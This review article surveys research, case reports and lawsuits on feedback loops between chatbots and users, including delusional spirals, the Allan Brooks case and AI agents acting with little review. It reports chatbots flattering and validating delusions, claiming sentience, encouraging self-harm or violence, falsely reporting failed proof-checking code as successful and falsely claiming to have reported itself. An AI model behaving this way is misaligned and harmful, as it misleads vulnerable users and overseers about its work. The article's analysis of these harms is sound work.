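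Whether a run of delusional messages lasts could depend on how strongly the individual chatbot influences itself. If we replace each message in the equations with its average probability, a chatbot with average self-influence can't keep a run going by itself, and its rate of delusional messages falls back to about 10 per cent. With a self-influence of 1.65, one standard deviation above the average, an established run settles at about 90 per cent. This resembles the threshold in Ghosh and colleagues' equation, but it is only an approximation, since real conversations vary around these averages and end.

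### Why chatbot self-influence came out on top

Mehta and colleagues also calculated how much influence had accumulated at each point in the real conversations. On average, the chatbot's self-influence raised the log-odds of a delusional chatbot message by 1.09, and the user's influence on the chatbot raised them by 0.24. For user messages, the user's self-influence raised the log-odds by 0.39 and the chatbot's influence on the user raised them by 0.38. The chatbot's self-influence had multiplied the odds of delusion by more than seven in about a quarter of chatbot messages, while the user's self-influence was that strong in less than 3 per cent of user messages.

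The chatbot's influence on itself also lasted longest. Its accumulated level remained correlated with its earlier level for 17 of the chatbot's messages, compared with 10 messages for the user's self-influence, 9 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 4 for the user's influence on the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it.

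The difference between chatbots' and users' self-influence comes mostly from how often each sent delusional messages. Per message, a chatbot's self-influence was only slightly stronger and longer-lasting than a user's, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. But chatbots sent delusional messages at nearly twice the rate, which gave the influence more chances to accumulate. A chatbot that made fewer delusional statements would have far fewer earlier statements of that kind to stay consistent with.

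Mehta and colleagues use "sycophancy" only for the two paths between user and chatbot. A developer could therefore reduce sycophancy and still have a chatbot that keeps elaborating on a claim it made twenty messages earlier.

### One-way or two-way influence

If chatbots only echo what users already believe, the path from chatbot to user should add nothing to the model. Mehta and colleagues tested this by fitting a one-way version of their model, in which users influence themselves and the chatbot but the chatbot does not influence users.

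They compared the two versions by log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data (higher is better). The two-way model scored −128,698.67 and the one-way model −130,192.91. Twice the difference is 2,988.49. If the extra path had no effect and the rest of the model were correct, a value above about 16 would occur by chance only once in a thousand tests. The two-way model therefore fits the logs better by more than chance can explain.

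A large test statistic doesn't imply a large effect, because with 180,921 user messages in the logs, even a weak path would easily be statistically significant. On average, the two-way model gives the actual label of a user message a probability about 0.8 per cent higher than the one-way model does. The path's estimated strength is a better measure of the effect. One delusional reply is estimated to multiply the odds that the user's next message will be delusional by 1.7, which raises the probability from 5 to 8 per cent for the average user. That is a modest effect for one message, but these users received tens of thousands of delusional replies in total.

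### What else could produce the same pattern

The test shows that a chatbot's earlier messages help predict a user's later ones, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this *Granger causality*. Mehta and colleagues point out that coming first is necessary for causing something but not sufficient.

A persistent topic is probably the most serious alternative explanation to feedback. Suppose a man has 100 conversations of equal length with a chatbot, 20 about his theory of physics and the rest about cooking. In the physics conversations, a random 80 per cent of the chatbot's messages and a random 40 per cent of his own are delusional. In the cooking conversations, none are. No message influences any other, yet the chatbot's next message is delusional 80 per cent of the time after a delusional reply and about 4 per cent of the time after any other reply.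 For the man's next message, the figures are 40 per cent and about 2 per cent.

Someone who saw only the labels would conclude that the chatbot strongly influenced both itself and the man. Controlling for his previous message would not fully correct this error, because a sober message from him might come from either kind of conversation, while a delusional reply from the chatbot could only come from a conversation about physics. Mehta and colleagues' model is open to the same error because its baselines differ between people but not between one person's conversations. Some of the estimated influence, especially the slowly decaying self-influence, may therefore be due to the conversation's topic.

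The labelling could add to this. The language model was given three earlier messages as context, so it may have been more likely to label an ambiguous message delusional when it came just after a delusional exchange. Random labelling errors would tend to make the paths harder to detect, but errors that carry over from one message to the next can make messages appear dependent when they were not.

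The labels also describe what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed. A user may play along with a story for weeks without believing it, or hold a firm delusion while writing about other things. Some of these conversations appeared to begin as fiction or role-play and later turn into real belief, and a yes-or-no label can't show when that happened. It also can't show whether a belief grew more extreme, because a claim to have made a minor discovery counts the same as a claim to have found a new law of nature.

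Weilnhammer and colleagues' experiment with replaced replies is better evidence of causation than the logs, because the researchers changed the replies themselves, but its users were simulated. The logs show that real conversations follow the pattern expected if the user and the AI influence each other, though that pattern could easily have been absent.

### What the conversations contain

Moore and colleagues developed 28 labels for the messages in these logs, including romantic interest, claims of sentience and thoughts of violence. The logs contain 4,761 conversations. Half have 14 messages or fewer, and the longest has 5,067.

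Nine logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience. All 19 users wrote to the chatbot as if it were sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise implied that it was sentient. Such claims appeared in 21.2 per cent of chatbot messages. This is one of the more reliable figures in the study, since human raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages the labelling model had flagged in their sample.

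The model also labelled 37.5 per cent of chatbot messages as attributing grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. The raters confirmed only 4 of 13 messages flagged this way and often disagreed with each other, so the true share may be much lower. The preprint gives the share of sycophantic messages as more than 70 per cent in one place and more than 80 per cent in another. Both figures include messages that only summarized what the user had said, which is not necessarily flattery.

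Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots rephrase a user's remark, extend it, and then tell the user it was unusual and important. One user suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore the idea and called it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". The baker's chatbot did much the same when it described three requests for bread as unmet demand.

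Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged and confirmed 69 that expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts and 82 that expressed violent thoughts towards others. When users expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4 per cent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots discouraged violence in 16.7 per cent of cases. The preprint gives two different rates for encouraging violence, 33.3 per cent in one passage and 17 per cent in another.

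The researchers checked all the flagged user messages this way, but only a sample of the replies. In that sample, raters confirmed only 3 of 10 replies flagged as facilitating self-harm and 3 of 10 flagged as facilitating violence. The reported rates of encouragement could therefore be too high, although the confirmed examples are serious. One chatbot responded to a user's threat to kill people at an AI company by describing a later act of revenge.

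### What goes with longer conversations

A feedback loop has more time to grow in a longer conversation. Moore and colleagues estimated how many messages usually followed each type of message, taking into account how far into the conversation it appeared. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer.

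When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Users endorsed fewer delusions just after such declarations. The intimacy may therefore do more to keep the user in the conversation than to strengthen a delusion at that moment.

But the association with length doesn't show that affection prolonged these conversations. A user who is lonely one evening may write more tenderly and also stay longer, whatever the chatbot replies. Moore and colleagues say that their results are correlations and that the labelled behaviours can occur in conversations without delusions.

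### Ordinary conversations with Claude

The 19 logs can't show how common such conversations are, because the researchers kept only logs with signs of delusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed a broader sample of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations and another rated the rest, so that the researchers did not read users' messages.

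They looked for three kinds of *disempowerment potential*. A conversation has the potential for *reality distortion* if it could give the user false beliefs, for *value judgment distortion* if the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot, and for *action distortion* if the user hands over personal decisions. At the severe level, potential for reality distortion was the most common, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. This category includes giving the user fabricated information as well as confirming a delusion.

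Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual distortion, not just the potential for it. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Some of these users then sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In another 0.018 per cent, users had taken an action that apparently conflicted with their own values, often sending a message the chatbot had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures probable lower bounds because users don't always return to tell a chatbot what they did.

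The findings on how conversations developed bear most directly on amplification. In most conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Typically, the user sought confirmation, the chatbot gave it emphatically, and the user built on the answer. The chatbot rarely fabricated anything outright. In one group of conversations, users began with a suspicion and ended with a conspiracy involving relatives, colleagues and intelligence services.

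By contrast, most conversations about moral judgments and personal decisions stayed at about the same level, with users returning for a verdict or an instruction at each step. A substantial number of those about decisions did escalate, however. A plan that grows from turn to turn, as the baker's did, may therefore be less typical than a belief that does. But the study treated each conversation separately, so it would miss a plan that grew over several days.

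In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations with any of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, and to those in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of a regrettable action received less approval, presumably because the user had noticed that something was wrong.

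OpenAI added this kind of feedback to the training of GPT-4o in April 2025, which suggests how training on user feedback could reward the feedback loop within a conversation. This may not happen in every system. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the selection did not much change how disempowering the answers were.

In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of the increase. But the mix of people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the change to any particular model.

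### OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.07 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. These signs appeared in about 0.01 per cent of messages. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The two groups overlap.

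The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the first rate to roughly 800 million weekly users and got an estimate of about 560,000 people. This figure indicates the possible scale but is only as reliable as the rate, which OpenAI calls an initial estimate. OpenAI also warns that small differences in measurement can change the rate considerably.

The difficulty is the same as in screening for a rare disease. Suppose that only 0.02 per cent of users really showed such signs, and that a detector found 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 0.068 per cent of users, close to OpenAI's figure, and almost three quarters of them would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it must accept some false positives to find enough real cases, but its announcement gives no error rates, so readers can't calculate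 how many of the flagged users are false positives.

Even a perfect count would not show how many emergencies ChatGPT had caused or worsened. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and some people who experience them now use ChatGPT. OpenAI's estimate includes people who became ill for unrelated reasons and mentioned it once, as well as people whose delusions grew over months of conversation.

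### Severe cases and population rates

OpenAI's 0.07 per cent and Anthropic's 0.076 per cent measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness in a week, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations that could distort a user's beliefs. If every Claude user had ten conversations a week and no user had more than one severe conversation, 0.76 per cent of users would be affected each week. If a few users accounted for most of the severe conversations, the share of users affected would be far smaller.

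The logs donated by 19 people show, message by message, what happened in severe cases. They can't be used to estimate how likely a conversation with the same features is to end badly, because the researchers never saw the conversations that had those features and ended well.

Claims of sentience appeared in 18 of the 19 logs, or 95 per cent, but they may still be a poor way to identify users in delusional spirals. Suppose that one chatbot user in 10,000 enters a spiral, and that 95 per cent of these users see such a claim, along with 5 per cent of everyone else. Only about 1 in 500 users who see a claim would then be in a spiral, though that is nearly twenty times the average user's risk. The 1 in 10,000 and the 5 per cent are invented. To replace them with real numbers, researchers would have to follow a large group of ordinary users over many conversations and find out what happened to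 them.

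## Case reports, interviews and lawsuits

A case report follows one person from an early message to what happened afterwards. It can show the order of events, what the user and the chatbot each contributed, and sometimes what ended the episode, but it can't establish how often such episodes occur or what the person would have done without a chatbot.

### A question about pi

The most fully documented case is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent about three weeks convinced that he had discovered a world-changing kind of mathematics. The New York Times analysed his ChatGPT history, in which he wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, about 11 for each of his. The newspaper's reconstruction is also available as DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Milton's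 *Man vs. Machine* (2026) dates many of the steps.

The conversation began when Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers that reply the point at which ChatGPT's answers changed from fairly plain and accurate to flattering.

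| May 2025 | What Brooks wrote or did | What ChatGPT contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Suggested that numbers might change over time, and asked whether he sounded delusional | Told him he was not, and proposed a manifesto |
| 8 | Asked where else the theory might apply | Said it was worth patenting, and proposed cryptography |
| 13 | Asked whether the two of them were stuck in a role-play | Denied it, and told him the work was real |
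| 15 | Warned security agencies that their encryption was unsafe | Had claimed to break the encryption, and prepared the documents he sent |
| 17 | Worried about having told them | Said that a security agency was probably watching him |
| 18 | Asked whether ChatGPT was self-aware | Said that with him it was the closest to sentience it had ever been |
| 24 | Took the claims to another chatbot | Defended them, then admitted that they were false |

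Most of the escalation in the right-hand column came from ChatGPT. Brooks supplied a vague idea about numbers, and ChatGPT added the claims about broken encryption, danger to the world and surveillance. After the first day, Brooks mainly added doubt. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Together, those answers were little better as evidence than a single answer, because ChatGPT's earlier claims were already in its context each time it replied.

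Brooks also asked for proof. ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack the encryption, but when they made little progress, it falsely reported that they had worked. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the New York Times, said that language models often cheat when asked to verify something with code. Brooks had not finished high school and couldn't tell a real test from a fake one.

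### From belief to action

Brooks started with a small step, paying for a ChatGPT subscription when he hit the limits of the free version. Within days he was writing to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, and had changed his professional profile to call himself an independent researcher. ChatGPT made these steps easier by naming the agencies, drafting the messages and suggesting the new job title. It later provided shopping links for equipment to start building a laboratory.

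Actions normally bring outside evidence, and contacting dozens of experts brought him some. Almost none of them answered, and the one mathematician who did asked for proof. Their silence was some evidence that the discovery wasn't real, but ChatGPT told him that people weren't responding because his findings were so serious. By that explanation, silence confirmed the discovery just as a reply would have, so no result could have lowered his confidence.

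Brooks's older brother visited, was shocked, and told him to snap out of it. When he reported that his brother suspected mania, ChatGPT wrote a long message arguing that Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur, and offered to help him write a simpler version of the story for his brother. Four old friends were more encouraging, and his best friend got caught up in the excitement too. But they had formed their opinions from screenshots of ChatGPT's replies, so their enthusiasm was not independent of the chatbot.

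By then he was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, skipping meals and checking the street for a black van before he went outdoors, even though he was still asking whether any of it was real. His work suffered and his children noticed that he had withdrawn.

### How the episode ended

Google's chatbot Gemini broke the loop the second time Brooks asked it about his theory. According to Milton, Brooks had described the theory to Gemini about a week earlier, and it had replied that if the theory were viable, he would be a genius of a kind almost unknown in history. He later decided that his questions had been leading. On 24 May he presented the work as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was right near zero. For half an hour he passed answers between Gemini and ChatGPT, until ChatGPT conceded.

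The New York Times attributes Gemini's success to its fresh start, since it saw the whole scenario in one message instead of building it up over thousands. The reporters had tested this by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 short excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation and asking each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. So although Gemini freed Brooks, a model from the same company would have encouraged him to continue if it had started from the same context. The failed first check suggests that a fresh context isn't enough and that the question must also allow for the answer no.

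Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI, and it said it had. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole transcript, found this so convincing that he asked the company whether the chatbot had gained the ability to do so. He told Nolan (2025), for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that it had not. Adler also ran OpenAI's own detection tools on one conversation of more than 200 messages. They marked 86 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as unwavering agreement and 91 per cent as flattering Brooks for being unique. These figures show that the pattern was detectable at the time, but not how well the tools would pick out such a case among ordinary users, because Adler chose a conversation from a case already known to have gone badly.

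Specialists disagree about whether Brooks was ill. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks says he had smoked for decades without trouble. The therapist he began seeing in July, after the episode, did not consider him psychotic or clinically delusional.

Other users also describe delusions that ended because of something outside the conversation. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a man named James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot, recognized himself a few paragraphs into an article about Brooks. Milton describes Joe Alary, who spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment to build an AI companion. Psychiatric admission did not change his mind, and his chatbot supported his doubts about his prescribed medication. He stopped when programmers he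 had hired looked at his files and found nothing usable. Tom Millar, who had post-traumatic stress disorder and believed he had an equation linking it to quantum physics, gave up the belief after his wife left him. However, these accounts all come from people who stopped believing, and someone who is still convinced has no reason to tell a reporter about a delusion.

### A clinical case

Journalists rarely have medical records, but Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025) had both the medical records and the chat logs of a patient they call Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder, for which she took a stimulant, but no history of psychosis or mania. She also understood how language models work.

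After 36 hours on call without enough sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly for mundane tasks and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself. During another sleepless night she gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT told her it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It then listed traces he had left online and said that tools for digital resurrection were emerging. As she grew more convinced, it told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later a psychiatric hospital admitted her with delusions that she could communicate with her brother.

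The chatbot both warned and encouraged Ms. A, so counting its disclaimers would make this conversation look safer than it was. She also took an active part by asking for the magical realism.

She recovered fully within a week, on antipsychotic medication and without the stimulant. After she went home, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. She also went back to using ChatGPT, which by then ran on GPT-5, and found it "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and spent three more days in hospital.

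The two episodes allow a rough comparison within one person. Lost sleep and a stimulant preceded both, but the second arose largely without the active encouragement the chatbot gave before the first. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental, but they conclude from the first set of logs that the chatbot clearly helped the delusion to form. Both readings can be right if the delusion needed help to form the first time but came back more easily the second. The case can't settle whether that happened, and her recovery adds little evidence because her sleep, medication and contact with the chatbot all changed in the same week.

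### What the lawsuits allege

Brooks sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2025. Moore and colleagues count seven suits that two legal organizations filed against the company that month, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. Brooks claims that OpenAI cut short its safety testing and designed ChatGPT to be addictive and sycophantic. OpenAI called his experience heartbreaking and pledged to improve how ChatGPT responds to distress. It had not filed a defence by March 2026. Until a court tests it, a complaint is one side's account, with quotations chosen by that side's lawyers.

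In the gravest cases, users have harmed other people. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Relatives had known that his mental health was failing but not how much he used ChatGPT, according to Storyboard18's *US lawsuit links ChatGPT to fatal shooting, sparks debate on AI accountability*. He had posted some of his conversations with ChatGPT on social media.

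Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT at first confirmed his suspicions and soon began suggesting new delusions. The estate's law firm, Hagens Berman, summarizes the complaint in a press release, *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, which names the wrong state. The firm says that when Soelberg asked for a clinical evaluation, ChatGPT put his risk of delusion near zero.

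Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* describes an episode from the complaint that shows how such a loop might include events outside the chat. Soelberg noticed that his mother's printer blinked when he walked by, so he turned it off, which upset her. ChatGPT allegedly told him that the printer was a surveillance device. If so, he could have taken her annoyance at what he had done as evidence that she was spying on him. He later came to believe that she had tried to poison him.

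OpenAI has called the deaths tragic and says that ChatGPT is designed to calm distress and guide people towards real-world support. The last conversations, which matter most for understanding the step from belief to violence, are not on the public record. The estate's lawyers were still seeking the transcripts when they filed.

Two suits are under way. The executor of Adams's estate sued in a California state court on 11 December 2025, and the estate of her son, Soelberg, sued in federal court on 29 December. OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss the federal case because of the state one. He refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT's behaviour caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused her son's, and he did not decide either question.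 The state case has been consolidated with about a dozen others.

A suit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas makes similar claims against Google, alleging that Gemini fed his delusions until he was a danger to others as well as himself. Google has replied that Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. In another case against OpenAI, which Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarizes, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to kill him.

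A chatbot's advice to get help can also come too late. Nolan recounts the death of Alex Taylor, who had bipolar and schizoaffective disorders and believed that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. When he wrote about violence, the chatbot's first replies appeared to encourage him, but later ones urged him to get help. Police shot and killed him the same day, after his father had called them hoping he would get a psychiatric assessment.

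### Interviews with people who stay

Lawsuits over-represent cases that ended in disaster. *The AI Amplifier Effect* has nearly the opposite bias, because all 30 of its interviewees were still in intimate relationships with chatbots. The researchers recruited them through the Chinese social platform rednote and recorded more than 62 hours of interviews. Most were young women, ten also had a human partner, and their relationships with the chatbots had lasted between one month and almost five years.

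The interviewees knew that they were talking to software, and many had written their partner's personality. The study describes a feedback loop in which users help make the relationship feel real. It divides the effects on people's lives into positive amplification (healing, growth and empowerment) and negative amplification (dependency, withdrawal and drift), and attributes the difference mainly to the emotional state each person brought to the relationship.

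Eight of the 30 interviewees said that a relationship they had first considered virtual was becoming real, and *The AI Amplifier Effect* notes such blurring among people involved for more than ten months. The loop could strengthen the feeling over time, or it could equally be that people for whom the relationship never felt real had left by then. Interviews held at one point in each relationship can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also belong to the community they studied, which got them candid answers, but they acknowledge that it could have biased them towards favourable interpretations.

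In 2025 Adele Lopez described a stranger pattern on the forum LessWrong, often called *spiralism*. Users who had apparently never met posted similar mystical writing from their chatbots about spirals, recursion and awakening. Some posts included text for other people to paste into their own chatbots to bring out the same character. If that works, a belief amplified in one conversation can become the opening message of another. But Lopez collected public posts, which leave out everyone who saw such text and ignored it. The similarity might also come from the models' shared training rather than from users passing text to one another.

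### Whether chatbots only colour delusions

Sceptics hold that an illness produces the delusion and that the chatbot merely supplies its subject. Historical cases support this view. Milton notes that psychiatric patients in Vienna were already saying in the 1910s that projectors and X-rays controlled them. Pierre and colleagues add that the recent coverage could partly reflect a moral panic.

The argument is strong mainly because chatbots have so many users. If, for illustration, one adult in 5,000 develops psychosis for the first time each year, whatever technology they use, that would be 160,000 people a year among ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Many of them would talk to a chatbot as they fell ill, and their logs would show beliefs growing more extreme by the day. The Human Line Project, a support group that Brooks helps to run, had just over 200 members in January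 2026. A group like this could collect that many cases even if chatbots had no effect at all.

"AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis. Psychiatric Times (2025) raises alarm about chatbots but argues that it is far too early to add chatbot-related disorders to the diagnostic manuals. The label groups Brooks, whose therapist thought he was neither psychotic nor clinically delusional, with Soelberg, who had been unwell for years.

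Collections of harmful cases also leave out the people a chatbot helped. A commenter on *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* cites a study of chatbot users, based on 2021 data, in which 3 per cent volunteered that the chatbot had kept them from attempting suicide. Those chatbots were older and simpler, and the users' belief that they prevented a suicide attempt is as hard to check as Brooks's explanation of his own harm.

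Many of those affected are said to have had no psychiatric history, including more than 60 per cent of the Human Line Project's members, according to the group. By itself, this is weak evidence that they were not already vulnerable, because people having a first episode of psychosis have no earlier history of it. A support group may also hear from different people than a hospital does. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, reported in 2025 that he had treated 12 patients with psychosis-like symptoms tied to chatbot use, most of whom had underlying vulnerabilities. Pierre and colleagues suspect that a careful clinical history would reveal such vulnerabilities in some of the cases reported in the press too.

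Improvement after the conversations stopped is better evidence, at least for Brooks. He lost his conviction after about half an hour of setting two chatbots against each other, and there is no report that he took medication. Delusions in psychotic illness typically withstand contrary evidence. His belief was more like a mistake sustained by a source he trusted, and he gave it up when he stopped trusting that source. If he was not ill, an argument about the course of illness doesn't apply to him.

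The timing also offers some support. According to a New York Times passage quoted in *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025), OpenAI's leaders received a burst of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who had been having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the press coverage came later, so publicity probably didn't prompt the emails, although rapid user growth might explain some of them.

Chatbots also differ from earlier technologies such as books, films and radio in that they respond to what a user says, which matters for a feedback loop. McGill University quotes two Swedish researchers who observed that "books and films do not converse". A patient who heard messages in a radio broadcast in 1930 had to supply the messages himself, and the next broadcast did not respond to his interpretation. When Brooks feared that he had drawn attention, ChatGPT told him that surveillance was probable.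 The logs show that it responded this way, regardless of what he would have believed otherwise.

Better counts would narrow the dispute, but the companies hold most of the data. Santa Clara University reports that Adler has warned that the companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. Psychiatrists are therefore seeking logs directly from patients, a plan López González describes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

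Even if the sceptics are right that chatbots supply only the subject of a delusion, the subject can determine who gets hurt. A man who believes he has found a new kind of number may waste a month and embarrass himself, but if the same illness leads him to believe that his mother is spying on him, he is a danger to her.

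## Loops through actions, organisations and whole populations

Chatbots advised Allan Brooks and the baker and drafted text for them, but the two decided for themselves whether to act. Brooks sent the warnings to the security agencies, and the baker handed in her notice. An AI *agent* makes some of these decisions itself. It is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, edit files, send messages or make payments, and it may take dozens of steps before it reports back.

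### When the system carries out the steps

Suppose the baker gives an agent access to her email and her business account and asks it to prepare for 200 loaves a week. At half a kilogram of flour per loaf, she needs 100 kilograms a week. The agent finds a discount for a three-month contract, orders 1,300 kilograms and reports the saving. Her kitchen oven is too small for that much flour, so she tells the agent to find a bigger one, and it signs a two-year lease. To pay for the lease, she asks it to book a second market. On her first Saturday she sells 35 loaves. At that rate she would use about 230 of the 1,300 kilograms in three months.

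Each instruction made sense given the result of the one before. The baker need not have become more confident in the estimate of 200 loaves, because the flour contract had turned it into a commitment. The market evidence was as good as it would have been a month earlier, but by the time it arrived, the baker would have had to break a lease to correct the error. A loop that runs through actions can therefore escalate while the user's beliefs stay the same, which none of the mathematical models of belief can represent.

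Tools can also bring outside evidence into the loop sooner. The agent could have asked other stallholders how much they sell. A program that fails to run gives the same error message whatever the user hopes. But this evidence helps only if the agent reports it accurately, and ChatGPT told Brooks that its failed programs had succeeded.

### Software built on earlier software

Most field evidence on agents comes from programming, as the title of The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* suggests. In one analysis, Anthropic examined about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

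*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to keep extending its own code. Its 36 programming problems are divided into 196 stages. At each stage, the agent receives new requirements and its earlier code, but no record of the earlier conversation. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files. Later stages add two more programming languages, searches by code structure, automatic corrections and then three further languages. An agent that builds its first version around Python alone has to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the fifth. Early choices persist in the code, as they do in the context of a conversation, because each stage builds on the existing code.

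To measure the damage, Orlanski and colleagues gave every function, or self-contained piece of code, a weight:

weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

*Structural erosion* is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Ten functions with 5 paths and 25 lines each have a combined weight of 250. If an agent keeps adding special cases to an eleventh until it has 30 paths and 117 lines, that function weighs about 325, and erosion is 56 per cent.

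Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs. The code passed the basic tests at 64.6 per cent of stages at the start of the problems and 35.5 per cent at the end. None of the 15 models completed a whole problem without error. Telling the agents to write cleaner code lowered erosion at the start but did not slow its growth. Code from 473 human projects was about half as eroded and deteriorated less often, though they did not face the same sequence of demands. The newest OpenAI model in the test was GPT-5.5, so current agents may do better. The test also covers only the agent's half of the loop, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote all the requirements in advance and no user asked for more after seeing a good result.

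In real projects, the user is also part of the loop. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) compared open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with projects that did not. It estimated that adoption led to a "1.84x baseline increase" in lines of code added and made code about 9 per cent more complex than in similar projects without Cursor. A doubling of complexity then cut the number of lines added later by 64.5 per cent. Complexity therefore limits the loop, but only weakly at first. If the effect is proportional, 9 per cent more complexity reduces later output by about 6 per cent, and complexity would have to rise about threefold to cancel the gain in speed. A team could go on adding code for a long time before complexity slowed it much.

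### Who checks the actions

Code that an agent writes stays in the project for someone to read later, but a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace there. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how they review agents' code and approve agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more often. So did those who knew of security or privacy incidents or of concerning practices, perhaps because heavy users hear of more problems and face more requests for approval.

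These are developers' own accounts of their habits, from volunteers rather than a representative sample, but usage records are consistent with them. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues cite records in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble, which works for mistakes that are visible and reversible. The rising trust could be part of a loop in which each task that goes well leads to a larger task with less checking. It could also be a sensible response to a tool that has proved reliable, and the survey and the records are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

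### Consultants who pushed back

Organisations usually guard against such errors by having an employee question the system's output. "GenAI as a Power Persuader" examined how GPT-4 responds to that questioning. Employees of the Boston Consulting Group used it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, written for the MIT Sloan School of Management, where one of the researchers, Kate Kellogg, is a professor.

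GPT-4 defended its answers when a consultant challenged them, even when they were wrong. When the consultant asked it to justify an answer, it produced more statistics in support. If the consultant pressed further, it apologized, flattered the consultant and promised to try harder, but kept its conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and appeals to partnership.

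GPT-4 flattered the consultants but kept its answer, which is close to the opposite of sycophancy. The consultants' doubts should have reduced the loop gain, but they prompted GPT-4 to argue more for its answer. Like Brooks, who was reassured each time he asked for a reality check, the consultants were checking a claim with the system that had made it.

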